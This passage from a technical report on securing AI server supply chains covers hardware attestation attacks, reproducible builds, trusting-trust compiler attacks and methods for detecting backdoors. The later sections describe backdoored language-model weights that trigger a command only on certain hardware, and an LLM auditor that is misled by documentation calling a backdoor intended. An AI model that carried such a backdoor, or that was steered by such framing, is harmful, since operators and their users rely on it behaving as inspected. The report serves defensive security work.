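Intel and AMD regard such physical attacks as outside the protection they offer, a position Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025). SC Media reports that neither company intends to issue mitigations for TEE.fail. In its reply to the earlier attacks, Intel (2025) notes that an integrity mode on its newer server processors can help against duplicate addresses, and that owners can show which machines they control. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers a robust hardware fix unrealistic for now, partly because Intel, for performance reasons, dropped an older encryption design that resisted such attacks.

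In 2026, Shen and Qin published an attack that works without an interposer on Milan, the first AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. It requires control of the host and the ability to rewrite the motherboard's flash memory, for example through the BMC. They ran their own code on the security processor by exploiting a flaw in how it decrypts its firmware, which AMD had briefly acknowledged in 2021. They then found that AMD had protected sensitive fuses against reading but not properly against writing, and used this to recover the root seed *s*.

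With the seed *s*, an attacker can calculate every value in the hash chain and forge reports for any firmware version, including ones AMD has not yet released. AMD acknowledged the firmware flaw and issued a security bulletin in May 2026. An attacker who already has the seed can still forge reports after the firmware is updated.

### Proof of who controls the machine

Since the processor makers will not fix the physical attacks soon, several groups want attestation to show who controls a machine, so that users can rely on a cloud provider's guards to stop attacks the chip cannot prevent. AMD lets registered cloud providers use a signing key tied to the provider, and Intel has proposed certificates signed by a machine's owner. Sakurai's TEE Anchor works with processors from Intel, AMD and Arm. The organisation controlling the machines signs a certificate for each processor's unique identifier,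 and a verifier checks that the identifier in the attestation report matches. In tests this added about five milliseconds.

*Attestable Audit* (2026) similarly argues that nobody with an incentive to cheat should have physical access to such machines, and suggests that a neutral third party, such as a cloud provider, host them. This is sensible for a customer who rents a server, but it gives less assurance to an operator who buys one, because other people handled the server before the operator's guards did.

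### If someone had the hardware before delivery

Sakurai explicitly excludes hardware compromised in the supply chain from TEE Anchor's protection. An ownership certificate shows where a processor is now but not who had access to it earlier. A warehouse worker could fit an interposer, extract an attestation key and remove the interposer. The server would still arrive with the right parts and firmware, so a delivery check would find nothing.

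Someone elsewhere could then use the stolen key to run altered software and sign reports as the operator's server. An implant inside the server could also carry the key and sign clean reports about itself, which an ordinary implant cannot do. Researchers have not reported such an attack on a delivered AI server, but each step follows from what they have demonstrated.

| Action before delivery | What it could falsify later | What the operator can do |
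|---|---|---|
| Fitting an altered memory module (BadRAM) | The measurement of a virtual machine on an AMD server without the fix | Install AMD's fix and require its version in every report |
| Extracting an Intel attestation key (TEE.fail) | Any report in that machine's name | Reset the machine's attestation identity on arrival and accept only newer firmware |
| Extracting the root seed of a Milan processor | Reports for any firmware version | Stop relying on that processor's reports |
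| Keeping a copy of a DICE device secret | Reports for any firmware on that device | Ask the maker how it generates and destroys secrets, or choose chips that make part of the secret themselves |

Sakurai recommends a reset at deployment, using a function that Intel provides for its older SGX technology. Sakurai adds that attestation keys change with each security update, so installing an update on arrival and rejecting older versions should make a stolen key less useful. Neither step helps with Milan, where an attacker can derive the new keys too. Shen and Qin also showed that an attacker could burn their own public key into the chip, which would then accept malicious firmware carrying a high version number. If someone did this before delivery, reinstalling AMD's firmware would not remove the added key.

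The remaining option is to control the hardware during manufacturing. Apple says it photographs the components of its Private Cloud Compute servers at high resolution before sealing them, with an outside observer monitoring the process, and only then certifies the servers' keys. Apple can do this because it designs both the chips and the servers. An operator who buys GPU servers would need similar access to several manufacturers' factories or have to trust the manufacturers' own inspections.

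## Rebuilding from source and comparing the binaries

In most of the checks described so far, the maker of a component also supplies its reference value. If the source code is public, an outsider can produce a reference value independently by compiling the source and computing the digest of the result. If that digest matches the digest of the maker's file, the two builds produced the same file, so any backdoor must come from something both builds used, such as the source or the compiler.

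Comparing a rebuilt binary with the distributed one works only if the build is reproducible. The Reproducible Builds project, which has worked on this since 2013, defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate the file bit for bit (Levsen, 2026, *reproduce.debian.net*).

The outsider therefore has to know what the maker's build environment contained. Debian publishes a file with each package that lists the exact versions of the tools and libraries present during the build. A rebuilder fetches the source and those versions, compiles the package and compares its digest with that of the published package. If the digests differ, a tool called diffoscope unpacks both files layer by layer and shows where the contents differ.

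### Why honest builds differ

Two builds of the same source often differ even when nobody has tampered with either.

| Cause | How it changes the file | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The build tool writes the current date and time into the file | Give every tool the same fixed time |
| Build path | The compiler records the folder that held the source, such as a developer's home folder | Substitute a fixed path |
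| File order | Disks list the same files in different orders, and archive tools keep the order they receive | Sort the files first |
| Parallel work | Processor cores finish their tasks in a different order each time | Write the results in a fixed order |
| Local settings | Language, time zone and file permissions affect the output | Set them to fixed values |

Timestamps are the most common reason that builds fail to reproduce in several package registries. *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) summarises a study by Benedetti and colleagues, who built 4,000 packages from each of six registries under deliberately varied conditions. Timestamps caused 87.7% of the failures on PyPI, 92.4% on Maven (for Java) and 97.1% on RubyGems.

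The standard remedy is a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, which gives build tools a fixed time to use instead of the clock. Turning it on raised Maven's reproducibility rate from 2.1% to 92.6%. For PyPI, the setting and small changes to the packaging tools raised the rate from 12.2% to 98%. Most of the remaining Python packages run their own code during the build, and only their developers can fix that.

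### Rates for Linux distributions

In September 2013, when Debian first rebuilt its packages in bulk, 24% were reproducible. Levsen's figures for May 2026 are much higher, and they come from attempts to recreate the files Debian actually distributes, which is a demanding test.

| Distribution | Date of figure | Reproducible |
|---|---|---|
| Debian 14, in development | May 2026 | 97.2% |
| Debian 13, the stable release | May 2026 | 95.6% |
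| Security updates for Debian 13 | May 2026 | 82.7% |
| SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 16 | July 2025 | 99.5% |
| Nix packages | 2024 | Up to 93% |
| Arch Linux | November 2023 | 75.8% |

The Debian figures are for 64-bit Intel and AMD processors. The lower rate for security updates is based on only 15 source packages, but operators usually want to install those updates quickly.

The SUSE figure comes from a SUSE developer, who counted 16 problem packages out of 3,319 (Reproducible Builds, 2025). The Nix figure, from the June report by Reproducible Builds (2026), is up from the 69% to 91% that *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) found for 2017–2023. The Arch figure, from *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025), is probably out of date. The projects also test differently, so small differences between their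 figures mean little.

In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that new packages must be reproducible to enter the next release, and that existing ones must not become less reproducible. Existing packages that already aren't reproducible can stay for now. Ubuntu, which many AI servers run, takes most of its source from Debian but compiles its own binaries, so a successful Debian rebuild does not verify Ubuntu's binaries.

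A reproducible build may not stay reproducible. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) tested 18,904 versions of Android apps that had been reproducible when F-Droid, an app catalogue, published them. The researchers could still build 83.7% of them. According to the July report from Reproducible Builds (2026), 94% of those came out identical, so about a fifth of the original set no longer passed. Missing dependencies caused most of the failures. An operator who wants an independent digest should therefore get it when the software comes out and keep it.

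### Rates for Python packages

The rates are much lower for Python packages, which make up a large part of the AI stack. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich and White (2026) tried to rebuild popular PyPI releases with Oracle's Macaron and Google's OSS Rebuild, and compared the results with the published wheels (ready-to-install Python packages). The percentages below are shares of all the releases they tried to rebuild.

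| Stage | Macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Releases tried | 10,449 | 10,449 |
| Tool produced a wheel | 7,106 (68%) | 5,908 (57%) |
| Wheel identical to the published one | 1,092 (10%) | 1,131 (11%) |
| Python source confirmed to match the published wheel | 5,960 (57%) | 5,541 (53%) |
| Wheel equivalent once harmless differences are set aside | 3,588 (34%) | 4,374 (42%) |

If an operator rejected every wheel that differed from its rebuild, most of the alarms would be false, and staff would soon ignore them. Dietrich and White therefore wrote daleq4py, a program that disregards differences such as the version of the packaging tool, line endings and comments, but reports any other change to the Python code. They checked its rules by careful reading, not by formal proof, so a badly chosen rule could hide a malicious change.

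These figures cover only packages written entirely in Python. Neither tool rebuilds releases with compiled parts, so Dietrich and White excluded 1,731 of them. The study therefore has no rate for PyTorch or vLLM, which have compiled parts. OSS Rebuild also failed on LiteLLM 1.83.13 because it did not support that version's build tool, and Macaron failed on a test version of 1.84.0 because it could not obtain a required component. The malicious version 1.107.0 came as separate packages for Linux, macOS and Windows, which usually means compiled parts, so the tools would probably not have tried to rebuild it.

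A rebuilder also has to find the right source. Macaron failed at this more often than the other tools, and in 42% of its failures it could not identify or reach the repository. For the package freezegun 1.5.2, it followed the provenance attestation to the commit that had started the release. The project had updated its version number in the next commit, so Macaron built version 1.5.1. Rebuilders can avoid relying on tags and attestations by comparing a package's contents with every commit in the repository. Reproducible Builds' July report describes VCAligner, a tool that does this.

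Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, argues that Python needs an agreed way to do reproducible builds, and that it could probably work without extra effort from package uploaders. This would involve recording the tools used in each build. Even without an identical rebuild, users could check that record to find which packages were built with a tool later found to be compromised.

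### Parts of the AI stack that outsiders cannot rebuild

| Part | Can an outsider rebuild it? |
|---|---|
| Linux kernel and distribution packages | Yes, and for Debian the result is usually identical |
| Packages written entirely in Python | Often, but seldom identically |
| PyTorch, vLLM and similar packages | The source is public, but the GPU code normally needs NVIDIA's closed compiler |
| GPU driver | Only the part that runs in the kernel, whose source NVIDIA publishes |
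| CUDA libraries and GPU firmware | No |
| UEFI and BMC firmware | Only open versions such as OpenBMC, since server makers add closed code to their own |
| Firmware of drives, network cards and power supplies | Generally no |
| Quantized model | Usually, from the same full-precision weights |
| Trained weights | No, because training does not repeat exactly |

Firmware is not inherently harder to rebuild than other software. Volunteers now publish rebuild results for the firmware images of OpenWrt, an open-source system for network routers. Outsiders cannot rebuild most server firmware because the makers keep the source private. A maker could show the source to a trusted organisation, which would rebuild the firmware and publish only the digest. Buyers would then have an independent check on the build, although they still could not read the source.

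### Thompson's compiler

Rebuilding cannot expose a backdoor inserted by a compiler that both builds use. Karger and Schell described this danger in a security evaluation of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made it famous in a 1984 lecture.

*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) describes Thompson's attack. The attack depends on how compilers are built. Developers usually write a compiler in the language it compiles and use the previous version to compile the next.

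1. Thompson changed the source of the Unix C compiler so that it recognised the login program and added a backdoor while compiling it.
2. Thompson added a second change, which made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes into the new compiler.
3. Thompson compiled this altered source with the ordinary compiler, which produced a malicious compiler binary.
4. Thompson removed both changes from the source, leaving it clean.

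Anyone who compiles the compiler's clean source with the malicious binary gets another malicious compiler. The new compiler puts the backdoor into the login program, whose source is also clean. Reading the source of either program doesn't reveal the malicious code, and rebuilding either one with a descendant of that compiler reproduces it.

Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. He had also altered the disassembler, a program for inspecting binaries, so that it hid the extra code. According to Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), Thompson later gave assurances that the malicious compiler never left Bell Labs.

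The attack is fragile because the malicious compiler has to recognise its own source code, and a large enough rewrite of that code could stop the backdoor from spreading. An attacker can reduce this risk by making the compiler look for several different features of the source.

Other build tools can carry such a backdoor. In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with strip, a common tool that removes unneeded information from finished programs. They altered one copy of strip among the ready-made binaries from which the NixOS distribution builds everything else. Each altered copy then altered the next, although the source stayed clean. Because strip works on finished programs, rewriting its source would not have stopped the attack.

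Malka and colleagues then used the altered tool to build a complete graphical installer. Their harmless marker appeared in 3,790 of the installer's 3,791 programs that a user can start from the command line. The exception was Firefox, whose build instructions disable strip. Every package compiled and no functional test failed. An independent rebuilder starting from the same binaries would have obtained the same altered files and reported a match.

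### Diverse double-compiling

Diverse double-compiling uses a second compiler to check the first. Henry Spencer proposed the idea in 1998, and Wheeler worked out the conditions under which it is valid and gave the first public demonstration.

Let *A* be the binary of the compiler under suspicion, *s* the source code it supposedly came from, and *T* a different compiler for the same language. Write c(*s*, *X*) for the binary that results from compiling *s* with compiler *X*. The procedure is:

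1. Compile *s* with *A* and confirm that c(*s*, *A*) = *A*. If the compiler cannot reproduce itself, the later comparison will not work.
2. Compile *s* with *T* to get a new compiler, *B* = c(*s*, *T*).
3. Compile *s* again, this time with *B*, to get c(*s*, *B*).
4. Compare c(*s*, *B*) with *A*, bit for bit.

*B* normally consists of different bytes from *A*, because a different compiler produced it. But if *s* really is the source of *A*, both compilers carry out the instructions in *s*, so they should produce the same output from the same input. Compiling *s* with *A* gives *A*, so compiling *s* with *B* should also give *A*. A malicious *A* cannot interfere, because steps 2 and 3 never run it.

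Suppose *s* describes a compiler that generates compact code, while *T* generates longer code. Without a backdoor, *A* takes up 100 kilobytes. A backdoor adds 2 kilobytes of code that copies itself into every new version of the compiler.

| Binary | If *A* is honest | If *A* is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | 100 KB | 102 KB |
| c(*s*, *A*) | 100 KB, identical to *A* | 102 KB, identical to *A* |
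| *B* = c(*s*, *T*) | 140 KB | 140 KB |
| c(*s*, *B*) | 100 KB, **identical to *A*** | 100 KB, **different from *A*** |

The second row shows why an ordinary rebuild is not enough. The malicious compiler reproduces itself perfectly, and only the last row distinguishes the two cases. (The sizes are only for illustration, and the real test compares every bit.)

Wheeler's claim is that c(*s*, *B*) and *A* are identical exactly when *s* accurately represents *A*, provided that:

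- *T*, and the machine on which the test runs, do not contain a backdoor that affects the result in the same way as the one in *A*;
- *T* handles every language feature that *s* uses in the way *s* expects;
- the settings that influence the output are the same in steps 1 and 3;
- the compiler that *s* describes always gives the same output for the same input.

*T* can be slow, and can even contain malicious code, as long as that code does not affect this test. But *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* (2025) points out that Thompson's backdoor may survive if both compilers are compromised. To reduce this risk, Wheeler recommends a *T* from different developers, ideally one that no version of *A* has compiled. An old compiler is a good choice if the tester can get an authentic copy, because its makers could hardly have designed it to attack a compiler that did not exist yet.

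A mismatch does not prove that *A* contains a backdoor, because an ordinary bug in either compiler or a leftover timestamp could also cause the difference. A match shows only that the binary contains nothing absent from the source, so someone still has to read the source. The result also covers only the version tested. An attacker could put the self-copying code into the source of one release and remove it from the source of the next, leaving the backdoor in the binaries. Wheeler advises repeating the test for every release if possible.

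Wheeler's demonstration used the small Tiny C Compiler as *A* and GCC, the main open-source compiler, as *T*. GCC rejected the oldest version of the Tiny C Compiler until Wheeler removed some optional hints from its source. Such problems are typical, but a tester has to solve them only once and can then publish the digest for everyone else.

Malka and colleagues note that the method would miss their attack, because the altered strip would process the output of both compilers. That is true if the tester replaces only the compiler. Wheeler allows for a broader test, in which *A* stands for all the software on the machine and the tester rebuilds everything in a different environment. This should catch the altered strip but takes far more work.

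Applying the method to NVIDIA's GPU compiler requires the compiler's source code, so only NVIDIA, or an organisation to which it showed the code, could do it.

### Starting from a seed that people can read

A bootstrappable build removes the prebuilt binaries in which a backdoor could hide, instead of testing them. Every distribution starts from a seed, a set of such binaries that compiles the first packages. The NixOS seed contains about twenty programs, including a C compiler, and nobody can realistically read them all in binary form. Malka and colleagues placed their altered tool in this seed.

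The Bootstrappable Builds project tries to make the seed small enough to inspect by hand. GNU Guix, another Linux distribution, has reduced its seed to a single 357-byte program. That program builds a slightly more capable one from source, and the process repeats until it produces a simple C compiler. That compiler can build an old version of GCC, which builds newer ones.

Anyone checking the result can read the 357-byte seed and the source of each later stage, without having to trust an old compiler binary. However, developers have to keep very old compilers working on current machines, and the whole sequence takes a long time to run. Some languages are difficult to include because their compilers have always needed an earlier binary of themselves. The builds also run on an existing kernel and processor, which are not part of the seed and could in principle interfere.

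### What rebuilding would have found

The result of a rebuild depends on which source the rebuilder uses. The table assumes that the build is otherwise reproducible.

| Case | Source the rebuilder uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | The company's repository | A different file, which exposes the change |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | The release archive | The same backdoored file |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | The public repository | A different file, which exposes the change |
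| TanStack, May 2026 | The public repository, with a clean cache | A different file, which exposes the change |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0, October 2026 | The lookalike repository | The same backdoored file |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0, October 2026 | The public repository | A different file, which exposes the change |
| An insider's approved change | The public repository | The same backdoored file |

A rebuild exposes changes made after the stage where the rebuilder starts, so it is better to start from the public repository than from an archive the maker prepared or whatever location the maker's pipeline used.

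### Independent rebuilders

Few operators will rebuild thousands of packages themselves, but the rest can use other people's results. Dietrich and White's experiment suggests that the work takes a modest amount of computing time, at least for pure Python packages. Running both tools took about 24 days on one Apple computer, or roughly three minutes per release.

Several groups already rebuild Linux packages continuously with rebuilderd, an open-source program. In May 2026 Levsen counted about five installations for Arch Linux, five or six for Debian and one for Fedora. Levsen, who runs Debian's main installation, asked for more so that users would not have to put all their trust in one person.

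An operator can require agreement among several rebuilders. Reproducible Builds' June report describes a demonstration for Debian called repro-threshold, which requires signed confirmation from two independent rebuilders before it installs a package. An attacker who breaks into the maker's build system would also have to get the rebuilders to confirm the altered package. However, if the rebuilders all start from the same compromised compiler, they will all confirm a compromised binary.

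The rule can also be inconvenient, because installation fails if even one of a package's dependencies is not reproducible. On a machine that Levsen used as an example, 60 of 2,268 packages were not reproducible.

The attacks of 2026 showed another use for rebuilders. According to SLSA, a rebuilder can publish its own copies, and people who install those avoid the original pipeline and its faults, such as TanStack's poisoned cache. This works even if the build is not reproducible, but users then depend on the rebuilder's security instead of the project's.

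Google's OSS Rebuild rebuilds packages from PyPI, npm and Rust's registry, ignores harmless differences such as timestamps, and publishes a signed record when the rest matches the original. It covered thousands of packages when Google announced it in July 2025.

Rebuilding a package takes time, and the malicious releases of 2026 did their damage within minutes or hours. An operator who installs a package immediately and checks the rebuild result the next day may find that the theft has already happened. The installer therefore has to wait for the result, as repro-threshold does.

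An operator could apply such a rule today to the Debian part of a container, because the standard container image of Debian's unstable branch became fully reproducible in June 2026. The rule would not cover PyTorch from PyPI, which neither Macaron nor OSS Rebuild can handle, or NVIDIA's closed libraries.

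## Finding a backdoor when there is no trusted copy to compare with

If outsiders cannot rebuild a file, or the backdoor is in its source, an operator has no clean copy to compare it with. The operator then has to look for the backdoor in the file's contents or its behaviour.

### How people found the known cases

In March 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins on a development version of Debian were using far more processor time than they should. Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, was also reporting errors. Freund traced the problem to a backdoor in the XZ compression library and reported it five weeks after the first altered release.

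The SolarWinds backdoor went undetected for almost nine months. In late 2020 the security company FireEye, one of the victims, noticed that someone had registered a second phone to confirm an employee's logins, and that the employee had not done it. FireEye traced the intruders to the server that ran SolarWinds's Orion software, and only then took Orion's code apart and found the backdoor.

Callum McMahon of FutureSearch was the user whose machine ran out of memory in March 2026 because of the bug in the LiteLLM malware. McMahon was testing an editor plugin that installed LiteLLM as a dependency. Snyk dates McMahon's public report to 11:48 UTC, about an hour after the upload. The attackers then tried to hide the report by posting 88 comments from 73 hijacked accounts in under two minutes and closing it with the maintainer's account. Snyk puts PyPI's quarantine at about 13:38, much later than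 LiteLLM's figure of 40 minutes implies.

LiteLLM's October release had been public for less than half an hour when a researcher at Upwind reported it, according to The Hacker News.

All these files had passed the integrity checks that users normally run. People outside the supplier found the backdoors. In the XZ and March LiteLLM cases, Freund and McMahon had something to investigate only because the attacker had made a programming mistake.

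The sample is biased because it contains only backdoors that somebody found. It would miss one that used little processor time, never crashed and waited years for its trigger, and nobody knows how many like that exist. The quick discoveries of 2026 are therefore weak evidence about quiet backdoors. LiteLLM's malicious packages started stealing credentials as soon as they ran, which is much easier to notice than code that does nothing until an attacker triggers it.

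*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) cites similar older backdoors in the web language PHP and in two file-transfer servers, ProFTPD and vsFTPd. They went unnoticed for days until people found them through manual inspection and chance.

Digests become useful again once someone has identified a malicious file, because anyone can use its digest to search for other copies. In August 2025 the firmware security company Binarly found at least 35 container images on Docker Hub that still contained the XZ backdoor.

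### Comparing a new version with the last one

An operator who trusts last month's version can focus the search on what has changed since. Counting files would have been enough to detect the malicious TanStack packages. Ordinary updates are harder to check because a release can change thousands of lines for good reasons.

Kokkonis and colleagues built a tool called LILY that compares what two versions do. It uses fuzzing, which means running a program on a very large number of automatically varied inputs. For each input *x*, LILY records which kinds of system call the program makes. System calls are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file, start another program or use the network. Let *P*(*x*) be the set of kinds that the new version makes, *P*₀(*x*) the set that the old version makes, and *S* the collection of sets that the new version produces on ordinary test inputs.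 LILY raises an alarm if

> *P*(*x*) ∉ *S* and *P*₀(*x*) ≠ *P*(*x*).

A behaviour raises an alarm only if it is unusual for the new version and absent from the old one on the same input. Requiring both removes many alarms about legitimate new features and old quirks.

The vsFTPd backdoor opened a command line with full administrator rights to anyone who logged in with a username containing ":)". When the fuzzer eventually tries such a name, the server makes a combination of system calls that it never makes on ordinary input. The two releases differed by 1,407 lines in five files, and LILY's report pointed to seven of those lines.

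Kokkonis and colleagues tested LILY on 13 open-source programs, with real and invented backdoors. They ran it 20 times on each change, for ten minutes each time. It caught 90% of backdoors in single commits and 83% in full releases. False alarms occurred in 0.2% of runs on clean commits and 4.3% of runs on clean releases. Repeating the runs catches more backdoors but also adds false alarms. Over 20 runs, LILY caught every backdoor at least once, and it raised at least one false alarm on five of the 50 clean releases.

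The method has major limitations. It needs the source code and a small program that feeds inputs to the software under test. With older versions of these input programs, the detection rate for one library fell to 39%. The method also cannot find a backdoor that was already in the old version of the software. Fuzzing is very unlikely to produce the input for a cryptographic trigger like the one in XZ. XZ's attackers had also switched off the project's fuzzing, perhaps because code that the fuzzer could never reach would have stood out in its reports.

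LILY also assumes that a backdoor has to make system calls. That is reasonable for a backdoor that opens a command line, but an inference engine altered to insert a hidden instruction into some prompts might make the same system calls as a clean one.

### Reading compiled code

For closed software, an analyst has to start from machine code. A disassembler turns the bytes into processor instructions, which is straightforward. A decompiler then tries to reconstruct something like the original source. This is much harder, because compilation discards the names of functions and variables and rearranges the code for speed. The result is full of labels such as "FUN_00130550" that don't describe what the code does.

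The tools also vary in quality. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on a 50-megabyte web server written in Go. Ghidra, a free decompiler from the US National Security Agency, took 40 minutes to load the server and gave incorrect results, while the commercial tool IDA Pro took five minutes and gave usable code.

AI is making decompilation easier. Zorz (2026), in *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack*, reports that the security company Intezer used AI to rebuild source code for Slack, Apple's Finder and a backdoor made by the hacking group Turla. Intezer worked from the shipped programs and the vendors' documentation. Source code rebuilt this way would not normally compile back to the same bytes, so it cannot supply a reference value, but people and programs can read it.

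Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models*, combined decompilation with version comparison. Their system works in four steps.

1. Ghidra decompiles both versions, and a matching tool discards every function that has not changed.
2. A language model summarises each remaining function, starting with those that call no others.
3. The model scores how sensitive each function is, based on what it does, which resources it touches and what harm it could cause.
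4. The model reads the summaries of the highest-scoring functions and labels the update malicious or benign.

The researchers added ransomware, a remote-control program and an attack bot to six open-source programs, creating 294 malicious updates, and tested them alongside 98 clean ones. With GPT-5 mini, the system caught 64% of the malicious updates and wrongly flagged about 4% of the clean ones. Its alarms were correct 98% of the time, but that figure depends heavily on three quarters of the test updates being malicious.

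Udeshi and colleagues also compared XZ 5.6.0 with an earlier release. Of the 79 functions that differed, the malicious ones scored among the top five. The larger GPT-5 correctly classified the update as malicious. GPT-5 mini ranked the malicious functions highly but classified the update as benign when working from its own summaries. The XZ backdoor was widely known long before GPT-5 was released, so the model may have learned about it in training.

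### Running the software in isolation

An analyst can also install a package on an isolated machine and record which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. This works well against credential stealers. The March LiteLLM malware sent the stolen data to "models.litellm.cloud", a plausible-looking address that the attackers had registered only the day before. Snyk found that the malware also contacted another address every five minutes for further instructions. When Snyk analyzed it, that address returned only links to YouTube. The attackers could have replaced the links with a harmful program at any time, so a clean test on an isolated machine would not have ruled out an attack the next day.

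A backdoor can escape detection during a test by staying inactive until the test ends. The SolarWinds backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation and checked for signs that an analyst was watching. The XZ backdoor made no outgoing connections, because it waited for the attacker to connect to it.

Watching the real servers avoids the time limit. An inference server usually needs to reach only a few known addresses, so an operator can block all other outbound connections and investigate each attempt to make one. This is harder on a machine where developers install new packages every day. It also doesn't stop or detect a backdoor that works through the server's normal traffic, such as a model that gives a wrong answer the attacker chose.

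### Comparing two suppliers' products

A tester can also give the same inputs to two products that should behave identically, such as two inference engines or two makers' GPUs running the same model file. If only one of them has a backdoor, their outputs will differ when the inputs include its trigger.

Comparing the answers of AI models is difficult because a tiny, harmless difference in rounding can change one word of an answer and then everything after it. The operator can reduce this problem by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the next word and allowing small differences, but a backdoor that changes those probabilities only slightly could then go undetected.

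CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes a case that this comparison could catch. Its researchers prepared a language model whose backdoor stayed dormant on an NVIDIA GPU but, with the same weights, ran a command on an Apple computer. Tests on the NVIDIA machine alone would have shown nothing wrong. But an operator who found the difference might easily have blamed Apple's hardware, when the backdoor was in the weights. The comparison also misses any backdoor in a component that both products share, such as PyTorch.

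### AI models as auditors

Grabowski and colleagues tested whether AI agents can find backdoors in compiled programs without the source code or a previous version. They planted backdoors in a web server, a network address server, a remote login server and a load balancer. The agents had Ghidra and other free tools, and usually had to give the exact location of the malicious function. A skilled human analyst could have spotted these backdoors fairly easily.

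In one success, Claude Opus 4.5 found a backdoor in the web server within five minutes. It listed the external functions each library used and saw that one library could run system commands. It then decompiled the code responsible and found that it ran any command sent in an undocumented part of a web request.

Claude Opus 4.6 failed to identify a seven-line backdoor in the address server dnsmasq. The agent found the right function and noted that it ran a command, but treated this as dnsmasq's legitimate feature for running scripts. It did not check the command's source, a message that anyone on the network could send. Quesma's results site for the test, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, lists Opus 4.5 as succeeding in 67% of attempts on a lightly disguised version of the same backdoor, and many other models as succeeding in none.

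An auditor that accepts innocent explanations is a problem when the supplier writes the documentation. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* gives an example from weight scanning.

The language model in that 2026 paper flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones. It flagged only one of the 47 when its instructions described the backdoor's effect as intended behavior.

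| Test | Task | Best results | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Udeshi and colleagues, September 2025 | Judge whether an update is malicious | GPT-5 mini: 64% of malicious updates | About 4% of clean updates |
| Quesma, 2026 | Find a planted backdoor in a compiled program | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 49% | 17% |
| Quesma, 2026 | The same | GPT-5.2-Codex at its highest effort setting: 46% | 0% |
| Vals AI's *ReverseEngBench* (2026), August 2026 | Work out what an unfamiliar program does | GPT-5.6 Sol: 61.4% of tasks | Not measured |

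The effort setting made a large difference in Quesma's test. GPT-5.2-Codex found only 9% of the backdoors at its normal setting. In the February results, models raised false alarms on clean programs 28% of the time. Grabowski and colleagues want a false alarm rate below 0.001% for practical use. The 0% in the table doesn't show that a model meets this target, because the whole benchmark has only 33 tasks. Reasonable confidence in a rate that low would require testing about 300,000 clean programs without a false alarm.

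Quesma's table includes no model from the second half of 2026. The August benchmark is more recent, but it measures understanding, which is only part of finding a backdoor. Zhang (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, explains that experts wrote the benchmark's 19 programs from scratch so that no model could recognise them from training. They compiled the programs into 262 binaries, many with protections that hinder analysis, and set six tasks for each binary. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six tasks for 31.5% of all the binaries and 8% of the malware binaries. It did best on firmware, at 83%, but there were only six firmware binaries.

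These scores probably understate what the newest models can do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that this later model reverse-engineered the software of an up-to-date phone and found a flaw that let an app change text messages it was only allowed to read. On a separate set of attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI found logic flaws in macOS, the Rust compiler, the Linux kernel's eBPF subsystem, and Caliptra, the open design that chips use to measure their own firmware. These flaws were honest mistakes, but an attacker who wants deniability would make a backdoor look like an honest mistake, so a tool that finds such mistakes should sometimes find backdoors too.

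Cost limits how widely operators can use such agents. In Vals AI's published runs, analysing one binary cost from about $7 to more than $130. At $40 per package, analysing 11,508 packages once would cost about $460,000, not including repeat analyses after updates.

### One bad package among 11,508

The 48 AI projects that Cesarano and Monperrus studied depend on 11,508 packages. Suppose exactly one contains a backdoor, and a detector catches half of bad packages and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. It will raise about 0.01 × 11,507 ≈ 115 false alarms, and the expected number of real finds is 0.5. The chance that a flagged package is bad is

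> 0.5 / (0.5 + 115) ≈ 0.4%,

or about 1 in 230. If an engineer needs two hours to dismiss each alarm, the work takes nearly six weeks, and there is an even chance that the bad package was never on the list.

The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Expected finds | False alarms | Chance that a flagged package is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.5 | 115 | 1 in 230 |
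| The detector catches every bad package | 1 | 115 | 1 in 116 |
| It wrongly flags 0.1% of good packages | 0.5 | 12 | 1 in 24 |
| It wrongly flags 0.001% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 in 5 |
| The operator checks only 200 recently changed packages, including the bad one | 0.5 | 2 | 1 in 5 |
| A second, independent detector with the same rates must agree | 0.25 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| Rates from Udeshi and colleagues | 0.64 | 460 | 1 in 720 |
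| Rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Quesma's test | 0.49 | 1,960 | 1 in 4,000 |

Catching every bad package makes an alarm only twice as informative, while cutting false alarms to a tenth makes it almost ten times as informative. Narrowing the search helps even more, which is a strong argument for checking updates as they arrive instead of scanning the whole stack at once. This approach requires the older packages to be clean already.

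If both detectors react to the same oddities, such as a legitimate program that runs system commands, they would raise mostly the same false alarms, and the second detector would help less than the table suggests. An easier second step is to have the AI agent prove its finding by triggering the backdoor on an isolated machine. Most false alarms would fail that test, but so would a real backdoor whose trigger needs a secret key.

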